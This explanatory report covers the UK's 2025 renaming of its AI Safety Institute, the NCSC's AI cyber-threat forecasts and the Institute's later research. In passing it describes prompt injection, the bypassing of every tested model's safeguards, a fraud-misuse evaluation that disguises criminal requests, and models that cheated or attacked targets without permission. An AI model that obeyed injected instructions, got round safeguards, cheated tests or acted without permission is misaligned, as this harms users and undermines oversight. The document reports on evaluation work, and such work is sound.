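# The United Kingdom's shift from AI safety to AI security and its emphasis on cyber threats

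## The two government bodies and the terms they use

The AI Security Institute is a British government research body that tests the most capable AI models for dangerous abilities. It opened in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute. In February 2025 the government renamed it and said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyber-attacks and crime. Both names shorten to AISI, so "the Institute" is the more convenient label for the whole period. A second body, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), advises the country on defending its computers and networks, and since January 2024 it has published forecasts of how AI will change the threat from hackers. The two bodies rely on different kinds of evidence, and "security" does not always mean the same thing in their documents.

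### From taskforce to institute

The Institute grew out of a taskforce that Prime Minister Rishi Sunak and his technology secretary announced in April 2023. According to the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety*, it was first called the Foundation Model Taskforce and then the Frontier AI Taskforce ("frontier AI" means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time). The taskforce had £100 million in initial funding, and its jobs were to research and test the safety of advanced AI, find new uses for AI in the public sector, and strengthen the country's own AI capabilities.

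The science secretary, Michelle Donelan (2023), told a House of Lords committee in *UK Frontier AI Taskforce Update* that Sunak had announced a permanent successor to the taskforce on 26 October 2023. The AI Safety Institute launched on 2 November, the last day of the first AI Safety Summit, which brought governments and AI companies to Bletchley Park. Ian Hogarth, who had chaired the taskforce, stayed on as chair. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* announced testing partnerships with the United States and Singapore.

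*Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), from the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), sets out the Institute's founding terms. DSIT gave the Institute only the taskforce's safety research and testing, and kept the taskforce's other two jobs for its own policy teams. The Institute's mission was to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from sudden advances in AI. To do this, it would run evaluations, which are systematic tests of what a model can do and how well its protections hold. It would also do basic research on safer AI and pass information between companies, governments and the public.

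DSIT expected the early tests to cover four areas:

- **Dual-use capabilities:** help that a model could give to people who mean harm, for instance in cyber-crime, biology, chemistry, disinformation or acquiring weapons.
- **Societal impacts:** psychological harm, loss of privacy, manipulation, biased outputs, discrimination, and damage to democracy and trust in institutions.
- **System safety and security:** how easily someone can break a model's safeguards (the measures that make it refuse harmful requests) or steal the model itself.
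- **Loss of control:** whether a model can deceive its operators, copy itself or adapt to human attempts to intervene, and whether people could use it to build still more powerful systems.

This list is the baseline for judging any later change of direction. Hacking was on it from the first day, alongside bias and privacy.

The Institute received no powers to go with this remit. DSIT wrote that the Institute was not a regulator and would not determine government regulation. Its staff would not certify any system as "safe" or take responsibility for a decision to release one, and its tests had no pass mark. Its access to models also depended on voluntary pledges. The leading companies had promised the taskforce priority access, and DSIT said it would seek the same for the Institute. Three years later, the Institute still cannot compel a company to share a model and depends on developers' goodwill,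 according to Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*. They credit it with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in frontier models before their release, but think its access has come under threat. *The UK's AI Security Institute* (Taylor, 2026) also describes the Institute's position as delicate as calls for regulation grow.

The AI Security Institute is a directorate of DSIT, not an independent agency, and says it has more than 100 technical staff. Its place in Whitehall has become less certain. In October 2026 the minister for AI, Kanishka Narayan (2026), gave a speech, *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, which the government published under the names of the Cabinet Office and a Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade. This suggests that ministers have reorganised the departments. However, the Institute's website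 still listed it as part of DSIT on 30 November, when its directors, de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), posted their *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*.

### The National Cyber Security Centre

The NCSC, the older of the two bodies, is part of GCHQ, the intelligence agency that specialises in communications and computer networks. It has operated since 2016 and brought together units from MI5, GCHQ and elsewhere in government. It says it publishes guidance for businesses, public bodies and private citizens, helps victims contain and recover from attacks, and leads the defence against the most advanced threats, including those from hostile states.

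The NCSC's forecasts come from a team called NCSC Assessment, which combines classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic research and open-source material. The team described this method in almost the same words in *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (January 2024), *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027* (May 2025) and *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion* (November 2026). The classified material strengthens the forecasts because it includes what intelligence agencies know about foreign hacking groups, which university researchers rarely see. Its drawback is that the public sees only the team's judgements and cannot check the secret evidence behind them. Outsiders can still compare the forecasts with later events.

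The forecasts deal with break-ins to computer systems, a narrower subject than their titles might suggest. The 2025 edition explicitly excludes influence operations, such as covert propaganda.

The Institute, by contrast, works largely by experiment, giving a model a task under controlled conditions and recording how far it gets. Neither kind of evidence can replace the other, because a model may do well in a hacking test months before any criminal uses it, and criminals may do a lot of damage with a model that scores poorly.

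### What "safety" and "security" cover

In 2023 DSIT defined AI safety as understanding, preventing and reducing the harm that AI does, whether or not anyone intends it. The harm could affect one person or the whole world, and could be physical, psychological, social or economic. The definition covers almost any harm from AI, including harm from a terrorist's use of a chatbot.

The same document defined AI security much more narrowly, as the protection of AI systems from attackers who might disrupt, damage or steal them, or make them leak information. By that definition, an "AI Security Institute" would guard AI models against hackers, which is not what the government meant by the name in 2025. The phrase "AI security" now has at least three uses.

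One is protection from attackers who use AI. A criminal might ask a model to write a convincing fraudulent email or find a security flaw in a company's software. The victim may not own any AI. The NCSC's forecasts are mainly about such attacks.

AI security can also mean protecting AI systems from attack, as in DSIT's 2023 definition. The target is the model or the software around it. In a prompt injection, for example, an attacker feeds a model instructions that its owner never intended, sometimes by hiding them in a web page or document that the model will read. If a company has connected the model to its files and email, the attacker may reach those too. The NCSC left this kind of threat out of its 2024 forecast but included it the following year.

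In its widest use, "security" means national security, which includes chemical and biological weapons even when no computer is attacked. DSIT argued in 2023 that only governments could test models for such dangers, because the tests require very sensitive knowledge. That remains one of the better arguments for having a state institute, since a private testing firm cannot easily know which details of a weapon are secret.

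The three overlap in practice. Someone who bypasses a model's safeguards has attacked an AI system, but usually does so to get help attacking something else.

None of these uses plainly covers all of "safety", and the part left out matters more for the change of name. DSIT's examples of harm in 2023 included chatbots that gave biased advice or encouraged people to do harmful things. Such harms can occur without an attacker, as can accidents and cases in which people lose control of an advanced system. Loss of control is hard to classify because it need not involve an enemy, yet a government could reasonably treat it as a threat to the nation. Whether it belongs under "security" depends on how the term is defined, and the Institute's name does not settle that.

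### How a cyber intrusion works

An intrusion is a break-in to a computer or network. The NCSC's *Common cyber attacks* (2016) divides a typical intrusion into four stages called survey, delivery, breach and affect. The later forecasts divide the sequence slightly differently, but the order of events is the same.

1. **Reconnaissance.** The attacker studies the target. Staff profiles on LinkedIn help, as do questions that employees have posted on technical forums and the author names and software versions hidden in published documents. Scanning tools show which machines face the internet and what software they run.
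2. **Entry.** The attacker gets in through a person or through a machine. Phishing works on people: an email persuades someone to open a malicious attachment or type a password into a fake website. ("Social engineering" is the general term for manipulating people in this way.) Attackers can also try common or stolen passwords, or exploit a flaw in a device that faces the internet.
3. **Movement through the network.** At first the intruder may hold only one employee's account. By posing as that employee they can reach other systems and look for an administrator's account, which lets them map the network, take over more machines and perhaps switch off the monitoring. Specialists call this lateral movement.
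4. **Theft or disruption.** The intruder copies data out (exfiltration), redirects payments, or deletes and disables systems. Capable attackers then remove the traces, or leave themselves a way back in, which they may sell.

Defenders can stop an intrusion at any of these points, so an AI model that helps with one step does not necessarily help with the others. A model that writes flawless phishing emails, for example, does little for an intruder who has broken into one laptop but cannot get from it to other machines. The NCSC's 2024 forecast therefore rated "uplift", the extra ability an attacker gains from AI, separately for each step.

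Many intrusions depend on a vulnerability, a weakness that an attacker can use to gain access. Code that takes advantage of a vulnerability is called an exploit. A vulnerability is a zero-day if the software's maker has not yet issued a fix. Once a fix is available, the vulnerability is called a known vulnerability, but it remains open on every machine whose owner has not installed the fix.

Known vulnerabilities do much of the damage. A fix shows attackers where the flaw was, and they can work backwards from it. In 2023 the NCSC and National Crime Agency's *Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem* reported that in most cases an exploit was circulating widely on criminal forums less than a week after the fix. Owners are slower to install fixes. Microsoft issued fixes for its Exchange email servers in February 2023, and from June about 10% of the servers in the report's data still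 lacked them. Zero-days sold for hundreds of thousands of pounds, the NCSC wrote in 2016. Some criminals do use them, most notably the group Cl0p, but most have no need to because so many machines are neglected. If AI shortens the time between fix and exploit, it could therefore do a lot of harm without discovering any new vulnerabilities.

Ransomware is malicious software that locks victims out of their devices or data, usually by encrypting the files, so that criminals can demand payment for the key. Many gangs now also steal the data and threaten to publish it, and some do this without encrypting anything. The NCSC and National Crime Agency describe a division of labour among the criminals. Some collect passwords and ways into networks, brokers sort these and sell on the most valuable, and "affiliates" carry out the attack using ransomware from a specialist group, which takes a share of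 the proceeds. Attackers do not single out most victims in advance. The usual causes are machines without updates, weak passwords, and accounts protected only by a password.

### The probability yardstick

The NCSC's forecasts are full of phrases such as "highly likely" and "realistic possibility". These are technical terms. Military analysts at Defence Intelligence (2023) devised a common scale for them in the early 2000s, and an updated form is now in use across British intelligence assessment. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment (PHIA), a post within the Joint Intelligence Organisation, sets the standards for the profession, which has more than 1,700 analysts. The UK government's *Explaining Uncertainty in UK Intelligence Assessment* (2025) gives these ranges:

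| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | above 0% to about 5% |
| Highly unlikely | about 10% to 20% |
| Unlikely | about 25% to 35% |
| Realistic possibility | about 40% to just under 50% |
| Likely, or probable | about 55% to 75% |
| Highly likely | about 80% to 90% |
| Almost certain | about 95% to just under 100% |

Analysts use words because most of their judgements do not rest on quantitative data, and a figure such as 55% would look more exact than it is. The gaps between the ranges are also meant to avoid false precision.

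Some of the phrases can mislead readers who take them in their everyday sense. A "realistic possibility" is a little less than an even chance, which is higher than many people would guess. If an analyst's probabilities are sound, about three in ten of the events they call "unlikely" should happen, so one such event is weak evidence of a bad forecast. An "almost certain" event that doesn't happen is much stronger evidence, because no more than about one in twenty should fail to happen.

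Probability is also distinct from confidence, which analysts rate as high, moderate or low. Confidence reflects how good the information is, how rigorous the analysis was, and how complex and changeable the subject is. An analyst can think an event highly likely but have low confidence in that estimate, so a little new information might change it considerably. The NCSC included no confidence ratings in its AI forecasts of 2024 and 2025, although it warned in the second that "technical surprise is likely". Under PHIA's professional standards, analysts should also state whether a key judgement agrees with or departs from earlier published assessments.

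## The renaming of the AI Safety Institute in February 2025

On 14 February 2025 the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, told the Munich Security Conference that he was renaming the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. DSIT published his speech and a press release that day. On 24 February Kyle made a written statement to Parliament and sent a letter to Chi Onwurah, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee. The four documents share whole sentences but differ on whether the Institute was giving anything up, and the press release omits a risk that Kyle stressed in the other three.

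### What the government added and what it ruled out

The UK government's press release, *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, said the Institute would focus on "serious AI risks with security implications". Its examples were the use of AI to develop chemical and biological weapons, to carry out cyber-attacks, and to commit crimes such as fraud and child sexual abuse. All four documents list chemical and biological weapons first among the risks the Institute studies, and cyber-attacks second. Some of the trade press overstated the emphasis on cyber-attacks. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK's AI Safety Institute Rebrands Amid Government Strategy Shift* reported that the Institute would now be "dedicated to developing strategies to counter AI cyber threats".

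The clearest addition was a criminal misuse team, which would work with the Home Office, the interior ministry, on crimes that threaten British citizens. DSIT named AI-made images of child sexual abuse as one of the team's subjects. Earlier that month, the government had said it would outlaw owning AI tools optimised to produce such images. In the Munich speech (*Remarks made by Technology Secretary Peter Kyle at the Munich Security Conference*), Kyle said that reports of AI-generated abuse material found by the Internet Watch Foundation, a charity that traces such images online, had quadrupled in a year.

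DSIT also announced closer links with the parts of government that deal with defence and intelligence. The Institute would assess the "dual-use scientific capabilities" of frontier AI with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), the Ministry of Defence's science organisation. It would also work with the Laboratory for AI Security Research (LASR), a government-backed research programme, and build on the expertise of the NCSC. It is unclear how much of this was new, because the press release described the partnerships as future work, whereas Kyle (2025) told Onwurah in the letter that the Institute would "continue to work closely" with partners across government, and described the collaboration with Dstl in the present tense.

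Kyle also told the Institute to take a leading role in testing models from any country, "open or closed". (Anyone can download and run the trained parameters of an open, or open-weight, model.) He said in Munich that the government could not discuss the results publicly but would share them with allies. Earlier in the speech, he had cited DeepSeek, the Chinese developer whose open-weight model had surprised the industry the month before, as proof of how suddenly AI could advance.

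The Institute would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This was the only exclusion alongside these additions, and it drew most of the criticism. Its wording varied between documents, as did the treatment of risks that arise without a human attacker.

| Document | Bias and freedom of speech | Danger from AI systems themselves |
|---|---|---|
| Press release, 14 February | The Institute "will not focus on" them | No mention |
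| Munich speech, 14 February | Staff "are not looking into" free speech or deciding what counts as bias | Staff want to know how AI could "undermine human control" |
| Written statement, 24 February | The work "doesn't centre on" them | Risks may come "from the models themselves" |
| Letter to Onwurah, 24 February | The Institute "will not focus on" them; DSIT deals with them elsewhere | Same warning as in the written statement |

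The right-hand column matters because loss of control, one of the four areas in the founding remit, does not obviously belong under "security", yet Kyle explicitly placed it there. He told the conference that losing oversight of advanced AI, particularly artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people can), "would be catastrophic" and that the world must avoid it "at all costs". He cited the 2025 *International AI Safety Report*, which the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio led.

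Journalists working from the press release could easily miss this. In a Fortune report, *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic*, Meyer (2025) wrote that the Institute no longer seemed to be concentrating on the potential for "AI running amok". The speech contradicts that, and in late 2026 the AI Security Institute still listed alignment (whether AI systems reliably behave as their makers intend) and control among its research areas.

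The Institute also kept its work on safeguards. Kyle reported in Munich that it had found ways past the protections of every model it had tested, and that in 2024 models had for the first time performed at PhD level on sets of chemistry and biology questions. By the government's account, therefore, three of the four founding areas remained after the renaming. The dispute is about the fourth, societal impacts, and especially about bias.

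### "Won't change" and "renewed focus"

Kyle said in one sentence of the press release that the Institute's work "won't change", but that a "renewed focus" would protect citizens from people who might use AI against the country's institutions. Ten days later, he put more emphasis on continuity in a written statement to Parliament, *AI Security Institute* (2025), saying that the new name better reflected the team's "essential remit, and the priorities they have always focussed on". Ian Hogarth, the Institute's chair, had also said in the press release that the Institute's focus had been on security from the start.

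DSIT made its strongest statement in reply to a critic. According to UKTN's *AI Safety Institute rebrand is a ‘downgrade’ of ethics standards* (2025), a spokesperson said that neither bias nor freedom of speech had ever been a priority for the Institute, and that the announcement "makes that explicit".

On bias, that is hard to reconcile with what the previous government said when it opened the Institute. Civil Service World's *Government AI taskforce to become an institute* quotes a joint statement from November 2023 in which Downing Street and DSIT promised work on "all the risks, from social harms like bias and misinformation" to humanity losing control of AI completely. The Institute also acted on societal impacts, the part of its founding remit that covered bias. In its third progress report, it announced that Chris Summerfield, a professor of cognitive neuroscience at Oxford, was joining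 as a research director to lead its "societal impacts work". Meyer pointed out that the Institute also invited grant applications on subjects such as the manipulation of public opinion and bias in AI used by transport and emergency services.

There is better support for the weaker claim that bias was on the Institute's list of risks but probably never near the top. In *UK AISI Rebrand Highlights a Missed Chance to Champion Global AI Solutions*, Ayesha Bhatti agreed that the Institute had always concentrated "primarily on extreme risks", such as hacking and biological weapons. Bhatti works for the Center for Data Innovation, a think tank that wants countries to adopt AI faster, and had no reason to defend the Institute.

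On that reading, Kyle's two phrases can both be true. If few staff worked on bias, ruling it out would disrupt few projects. It would still change the remit, because ministers had promised in 2023 to look at all the risks and in 2025 named some that the Institute would not work on. The documents obscure this change by mixing tenses. On the same day, Kyle signed both "doesn't centre on", which describes existing practice, and "will not focus on", which announces a decision.

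The Institute also changed how it described itself publicly. In *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety*, Rachovitsa (2025) found that "societal resilience" had replaced "societal impacts", and that references to "unequal outcomes", "public accountability" and harm to "individual welfare" had gone. Rachovitsa, a specialist in human rights law at the University of Nottingham, concluded that the British and American institutes "now focus only on security risks". The changes in wording are good evidence that somebody revised the remit carefully, but the conclusion goes too far. The Institute's list of research areas still includes AI's influence on people's views, as well as alignment and control.

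Not everyone thought the remit had shrunk. The OECD's *AI Security Institute (formerly AI Safety Institute, AISI)* (2026), an entry in the organisation's database of AI policies, says the new name reflects "a broader mandate encompassing both safety and security risks". The entry is weak evidence that the remit grew, because it dates the renaming to January rather than February and none of the four documents describes a broader mandate in those terms.

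### The Paris summit and the Anthropic agreement

Britain had already annoyed many advocates of AI safety in the week Kyle spoke. The AI Action Summit, part of the series Britain had started at Bletchley Park in 2023, had closed in Paris three days before his speech. According to the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration*, 60 countries, including France, China and India, signed a statement in favour of "open", "inclusive" and "ethical" AI, but Britain and the United States did not.

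The government said it agreed with much of the text but objected that the declaration offered too little "practical clarity" on global governance and did not deal properly with "harder questions" about national security. Twycross (2025), a minister, repeated this explanation almost word for word in July when answering a Conservative peer. The government had signed other agreements at the summit, on sustainability and cyber security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a London research body that studies the social effects of AI and data, told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what in the declaration the government disagreed with.

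The United States objected for a different reason. The US vice-president, JD Vance, told the summit that too much regulation could kill the industry, and that the future of AI would not be "won by hand-wringing about safety", as Axios (2025) reported. The Law Gazette remarked that the two countries had declined to sign "apparently for contrary reasons". Going by their stated reasons, Britain wanted the declaration to cover one class of danger more fully, while Vance wanted governments to worry less about danger in general.

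Downing Street denied that it was following Washington. "This isn't about the US," a spokesman said, according to LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns* (2025). He also said ministers had always been clear about the need to have safety "baked into AI from the outset". Three days later, Kyle renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute.

In January the government had published its AI Opportunities Action Plan, an economic programme for building up the AI industry and using AI across the public sector. Kyle presented the renaming as part of the same effort. On 13 February he and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American AI company Anthropic, signed an agreement, which DSIT announced in the same press release as the new name.

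The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and Anthropic on AI opportunities* (2025) is short, voluntary and not legally binding, and it leaves later purchasing decisions open. The two sides would explore how AI could improve online access to government information and services. They would also look for ways to speed up scientific research, secure the supply chain for advanced AI, support start-ups and draw on Anthropic's data about how people use its models at work. A new Sovereign AI unit within government would manage the partnership, and DSIT said it would seek similar deals with other companies.

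Under one clause of the memorandum, the Institute was to "continue" its research with Anthropic on the capabilities and security risks of AI systems, so the two announcements were linked in substance as well as presentation. The Stack's *UK.gov takes a sharp right on AI governance* noted that only a few months earlier the Institute had tested Anthropic's Claude before its release. DSIT, the department that housed the Institute, was now seeking the company as a partner in public services. It later chose Anthropic to help build and pilot an AI assistant for GOV.UK, the government's website, initially for people looking for work. In July 2025 Kyle signed a comparable memorandum with OpenAI (2025). These agreements gave DSIT a commercial and political interest in firms whose products its own staff were testing, though none of this shows that the Institute went easier on either company.

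### Why the government changed the name

Hogarth said "security" was simply a more accurate label, and Kyle gave Parliament the same explanation. The record partly supports this, since the Institute had worked on weapons, hacking and the strength of safeguards from the start, and most people would call those security matters. Kyle also argued that the change brought the Institute into line with what "most people would expect" such a body to do, but he cited no survey. Birtwistle claimed the opposite, that the narrower focus was "out of step with what the public wants and expects", in a statement that the trade journalist Mark Say printed at length in *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. The wish for a more accurate label also doesn't explain why the change came when it did, after fifteen months under the old name.

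The government advertised economic growth more openly than any other motive. Growth is in the title of the press release, in which Kyle also described the changes as "helping us to unleash AI and grow the economy". He told Axios in a statement, "This is a technology we need to supercharge, not suppress." In Munich he argued that businesses will use AI only if they trust it, so a country that understands the risks can adopt the technology sooner. He assured companies that the Institute's testing was "not a barrier to market access" and not "a blocker to innovation".

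Computing's *UK's AI Safety Institute drops 'safety'* took the announcement as a sign that Britain would seek growth through innovation "without being hobbled by regulation". In Munich, Kyle argued that testing supports growth, not that Britain should regulate less, and the Institute had never had regulatory powers. His argument would also have worked under the old name, since customers want AI to be safe as much as they want it to be secure. The goal of growth therefore explains the announcement's tone better than it explains the change from "safety" to "security".

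The most common unofficial explanation is that the word "security" was meant to appeal to Washington. Meyer wrote of a strategy of "falling into lockstep" with President Trump. Rachovitsa described Britain as "aligning with the US's new priorities", and The Stack made a similar point. MacKenzie, in *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit*, a notice from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, mentioned the renaming alongside Vance's criticism of AI safety but did not explicitly link the two. Jackson (2025), in *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill*, counted the renaming among several signs that Britain wanted to keep the United States on its side. Onwurah's committee had by then asked the science minister, Patrick Vallance, whether the absence of a promised AI bill was a response to criticism from Vance and Elon Musk.

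The evidence for this is circumstantial, though there is a fair amount of it. The timing is suggestive, and Kyle praised American companies for having "shown the lead in taking security risks seriously". He also ruled out work on freedom of speech, which few people thought the Institute did. The 2023 launch statement mentioned bias and misinformation but not free speech. His disclaimer makes more sense if he had an American audience in mind, because Vance had just told the Paris summit that American AI would not become "a tool for authoritarian censorship". That is an inference, and a British audience may also have cared about the point.

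Other facts do not fit the theory well. Officials probably began planning before the summit, since they are unlikely to have put together a joint team with the Home Office in the three days after Vance spoke. Kyle warned of catastrophic loss of control, which was the sort of talk that Vance had gone to Paris to disparage. Kyle also ordered tests of models from any country, including the United States. Britain renamed its institute before the Trump administration renamed the American one, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025. Carvao (2025) interpreted the American change as putting innovation and speed ahead of long-term risk. The British government may still have anticipated Washington's preferences.

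Later events give the theory some support. According to Rachovitsa, Britain and the United States went on to propose a new name for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, through which such bodies run joint tests. The head of South Korea's institute confirmed to Yoo (2025), in *AI safety institutes remain focused despite politics, South Korean official says*, that members had discussed a change after the British and American rebrandings and that some of them had blocked it. So the two governments were acting together on names by the middle of 2025, but there is no proof that they were doing so in February. None of the four documents gives American policy as a reason, and Downing Street's denial concerned the Paris declaration, not the Institute.

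### The critics and the government's replies

The remaining explanation is that the government was retreating from harms to society. The Ada Lovelace Institute made this case most fully. Birtwistle accepted that national security was an essential duty and called fast action on criminal misuse "laudable". But he was concerned that ministers had "explicitly cut out" any attention to bias, leaving unaddressed a range of harms they had earlier promised to tackle through the AI Safety Institute. He pointed to the *International AI Safety Report*, which treats bias, discrimination and breaches of privacy as well-established harms of AI. Kyle relied on the same report to warn about loss of control, a danger whose extent he admitted nobody yet knows, but he assigned bias elsewhere even though the evidence for it is already good.

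Birtwistle also warned that neglecting bias could turn the public against AI, as scandals over biased systems in Australia, the Netherlands and Britain suggested, according to The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI*. If he is right, excluding bias works against the government's own argument that trust leads to adoption.

Meyer had asked the government who would now monitor bias and had received no answer by the time of publication. Kyle answered in the letter to Onwurah and in the written statement. He said DSIT was dealing with bias through the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports the development of technical and social remedies for discrimination, and through its work on AI assurance, meaning methods for checking that organisations adopt AI responsibly. This answers the charge that nobody in government would be looking at the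 problem, but it is less convincing as a replacement for what the Institute could have done. Kyle did not claim that either programme would test the leading companies' models for bias before release, and the Institute was the body with access to those models.

Full Fact, a fact-checking charity, objected on related grounds. Its head of AI, Andrew Dudfield, told UKTN that the move was "another disappointing downgrade of ethical considerations in AI development". He argued that openness and security reinforce each other, and that if the government stopped asking what data companies use to train their models, the largest internet platforms would settle the matter in private. DSIT replied that bias had never been a priority, but that the government remained committed to tackling it by supporting regulators and "market innovation". The spokesperson did not address the point about training data.

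Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, an American research group critical of the AI industry, was more concerned about the AI Security Institute's partnerships than about the work it had dropped. She took the partnership with Dstl to mean that the government was turning its attention to frontier AI in defence and national security. She argued that such systems are themselves a security risk, because attackers can exploit their flaws and extract sensitive data used to train them. Khlaaf welcomed the prospect that the AI Security Institute might investigate this, but she feared "piecemeal or superficial scrutiny" that would give the systems "a clean chit before they are ready". She wanted evaluators "insulated from industry partnerships".

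Part of Khlaaf's criticism rests on inference. DSIT described the work with Dstl as assessing the risks of frontier AI and announced no plan to deploy it in the armed forces. The Institute also does not formally certify systems as safe. Her point about independence is stronger, particularly on the day of the Anthropic agreement. The nearest thing to a reply is Kyle's remark in Munich that the Institute's work was "rooted in the strength of our partnerships" with the leading companies. He described the closeness that Khlaaf considered a danger as an asset. Both have a point, since the Institute depends on the companies' goodwill to see their models.

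A further objection concerned accidents. *AI Safety Is Becoming AI Security* (2025), from the American advocacy group the Center for AI Policy, observed that all the harms on DSIT's list had "a clear perpetrator". It argued that studying misuse alone was like ignoring the safety of an aeroplane and worrying only about who the pilot is. A model might fail in a power grid, a water system or a financial market without anyone meaning harm. Kyle addressed part of this in other documents. He told Onwurah that risks might come from the models themselves and that the country could not ignore them as it put AI into critical infrastructure. However, his examples were of systems escaping human direction, and he did not mention ordinary faults in supervised systems.

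Critics who called the change a retreat were therefore right about bias, which the government explicitly excluded, but wrong about loss of control. The documents leave much else open, including manipulation, privacy and damage to public trust, which Kyle neither assigned to the Institute nor ruled out.

Ministers continued to talk about safety after the renaming. In July 2025, Vallance told a House of Lords debate on AI legislation that the government agreed safety was very important and "that is why we formed the AI Security Institute", according to Parallel Parliament's record, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025). Some peers still objected to the name the following spring. In a debate published by Parallel Parliament (2026), the Liberal Democrat Earl Russell complained that the government had "conspicuously rebranded" the Institute while shifting its language from "safety" to "growth". He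 asked why, if safety was protected, ministers were so reluctant to put safety duties into law. The minister, Baroness Lloyd, did not discuss the Institute's name but replied that there would be safeguards in the AI growth lab, a planned scheme for trying out products under modified rules.

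## What the Institute has worked on under its new name

Peter Kyle promised in February 2025 that the Institute's work "won't change", but at the end of that year its director, Adam Beaumont, wrote in the AI Security Institute's review of 2025 that it had "shifted to a clearer, more focused remit, reflected in our new name". The Institute's research agenda, publications and grants mostly support Kyle. Nearly all the earlier research continued, including work that few people would call "security". The Institute did add work on crime, but hacking became a leading subject of its public output only in 2026, about a year after the renaming.

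### The research agenda of May 2025

The AI Security Institute set out its priorities most fully in *Our Research Agenda*, published less than three months after the renaming. The agenda lists six areas of risk and three areas of "solutions", which include successors to all four parts of the founding remit.

| Founding remit, 2023 | Research areas, May 2025 |
|---|---|
| Dual-use capabilities | Cyber misuse; dual-use science, chiefly chemistry and biology; criminal misuse |
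| Societal impacts | Societal resilience; human influence |
| System safety and security | Safeguard analysis |
| Loss of control | Autonomous systems; control; alignment |

Two more teams work on methods. One checks whether the Institute's measurements are statistically sound. The other tries to get the best possible performance out of a model, so that tests do not understate what a determined user could achieve.

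The Institute's work on criminal misuse was new, as the government had announced. The Institute also described societal resilience as "a new research activity for 2025", which is hard to reconcile with the view that ministers told it to stop studying society. The societal resilience team studied subjects including people relying too heavily on AI, disruption to the labour market, and harm to health from unreliable AI outputs. Its work on unreliable outputs partly addresses the Center for AI Policy's complaint that the new remit ignored accidents.

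Bias and discrimination are not among the listed risks. The Institute said it favoured risks that could cause severe and widespread harm or threaten national security, are made worse by the most advanced AI, and suit a government research body. Bias may cause harm widespread enough to qualify, but it is also common in much simpler systems, so it fits the emphasis on advanced AI less well.

Some of the work covered by the public agenda is secret. The Institute said it could not publish its full methods and objectives, and it gave no details on dual-use science.

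### Publications before and after the renaming

The AI Security Institute announces most of its research and agreements on its blog, so the posts give a rough check on whether the Institute's work matched its agenda. The table covers every post on the blog's main list from 14 February 2024 to 26 October 2026. Each post counts once, under the main subject of its title and one-line summary. Some posts are undated, but their position between dated posts shows which period they belong to.

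| Main subject | Year before renaming | Year after | 14 Feb to 26 Oct 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hacking and cyber defence | 1 | 0 | 9 |
| Biology and chemistry | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Fraud and other crime | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Loss of control, including alignment | 2 | 7 | 11 |
| Safeguards and attacks on models | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| Effects on people and society | 2 | 5 | 3 |
| Testing methods and tools | 7 | 5 | 6 |
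| Partnerships, general reports and other news | 10 | 9 | 6 |
| **Total** | **23** | **33** | **39** |

In its first year under the new name, the Institute published seven posts mainly about loss of control and none mainly about hacking. This is hard to reconcile with the trade press's idea that it had become a body for countering cyber threats. Over the following eight months, almost a quarter of its posts were mainly about hacking.

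There are two plausible reasons for the delay. Models became much better at hacking in 2026, which gave the Institute more to report. Research also takes time. In May 2025 the Institute was still planning to build cyber ranges, the simulated networks on which it would test complete attacks, and it published results from two of them only the following spring. A decision made in early 2025 to do more on hacking could therefore have taken a year to show in the Institute's published work.

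The count has other weaknesses. Many posts fit more than one heading. Four of the eleven recent posts under loss of control are about models that cheated or attacked real or simulated targets without permission, mostly in hacking tests. Moving them to hacking would give that heading 13 posts and leave loss of control with seven. General reports also cover hacking and biology. The main list leaves out at least one older post, on the opening of a San Francisco office. Most importantly, a blog shows only what an organisation chooses to publicise, and the Institute has good reason to keep its work on weapons quiet.

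No title or summary in the table mentions bias or discrimination in any of the three periods, so DSIT's claim that bias had never been a priority looks fair as a description of the Institute's output.

### The criminal misuse team

The team's job is to find out where advanced AI helps criminals do more than they could with the internet or the dark web alone, and to share its findings with AI developers, police and ministers. It works with the Home Office, law enforcement and the intelligence agencies. The team seems to have started small, as the Institute was still advertising for someone to lead it in July 2025, five months after Kyle announced it, in a post titled *How will AI enable the crimes of the future?*. Although the team was the main addition in the security rebrand, the Institute filed the post under "Societal Resilience", alongside its research on harms to society.

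In the Institute's early tests, staff wrote a large set of requests for help with crimes, some openly criminal and some ambiguous, and another AI model graded each answer as a refusal, insubstantial or substantial. The Institute admitted that this measured only whether a model would comply with a single written request, not whether the answer would be useful to a criminal.

#### The fraud study

The team's method became more realistic with *A Multi-Turn Framework for Evaluating AI Misuse in Fraud and Cybercrime Scenarios* (Mai, Gausen and colleagues, 2026), which tested 14 language models on romance scams, the impersonation of chief executives, and identity theft. Police and policy experts checked the scenarios. The researchers divided each crime into six stages, from planning to scaling up, and gave the model two requests at each stage. They wrote versions for lone criminals with and without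 technical skills and for an organised group. One set of requests stated the criminal purpose openly, and another hid it behind an innocent reason such as preparing a security talk.

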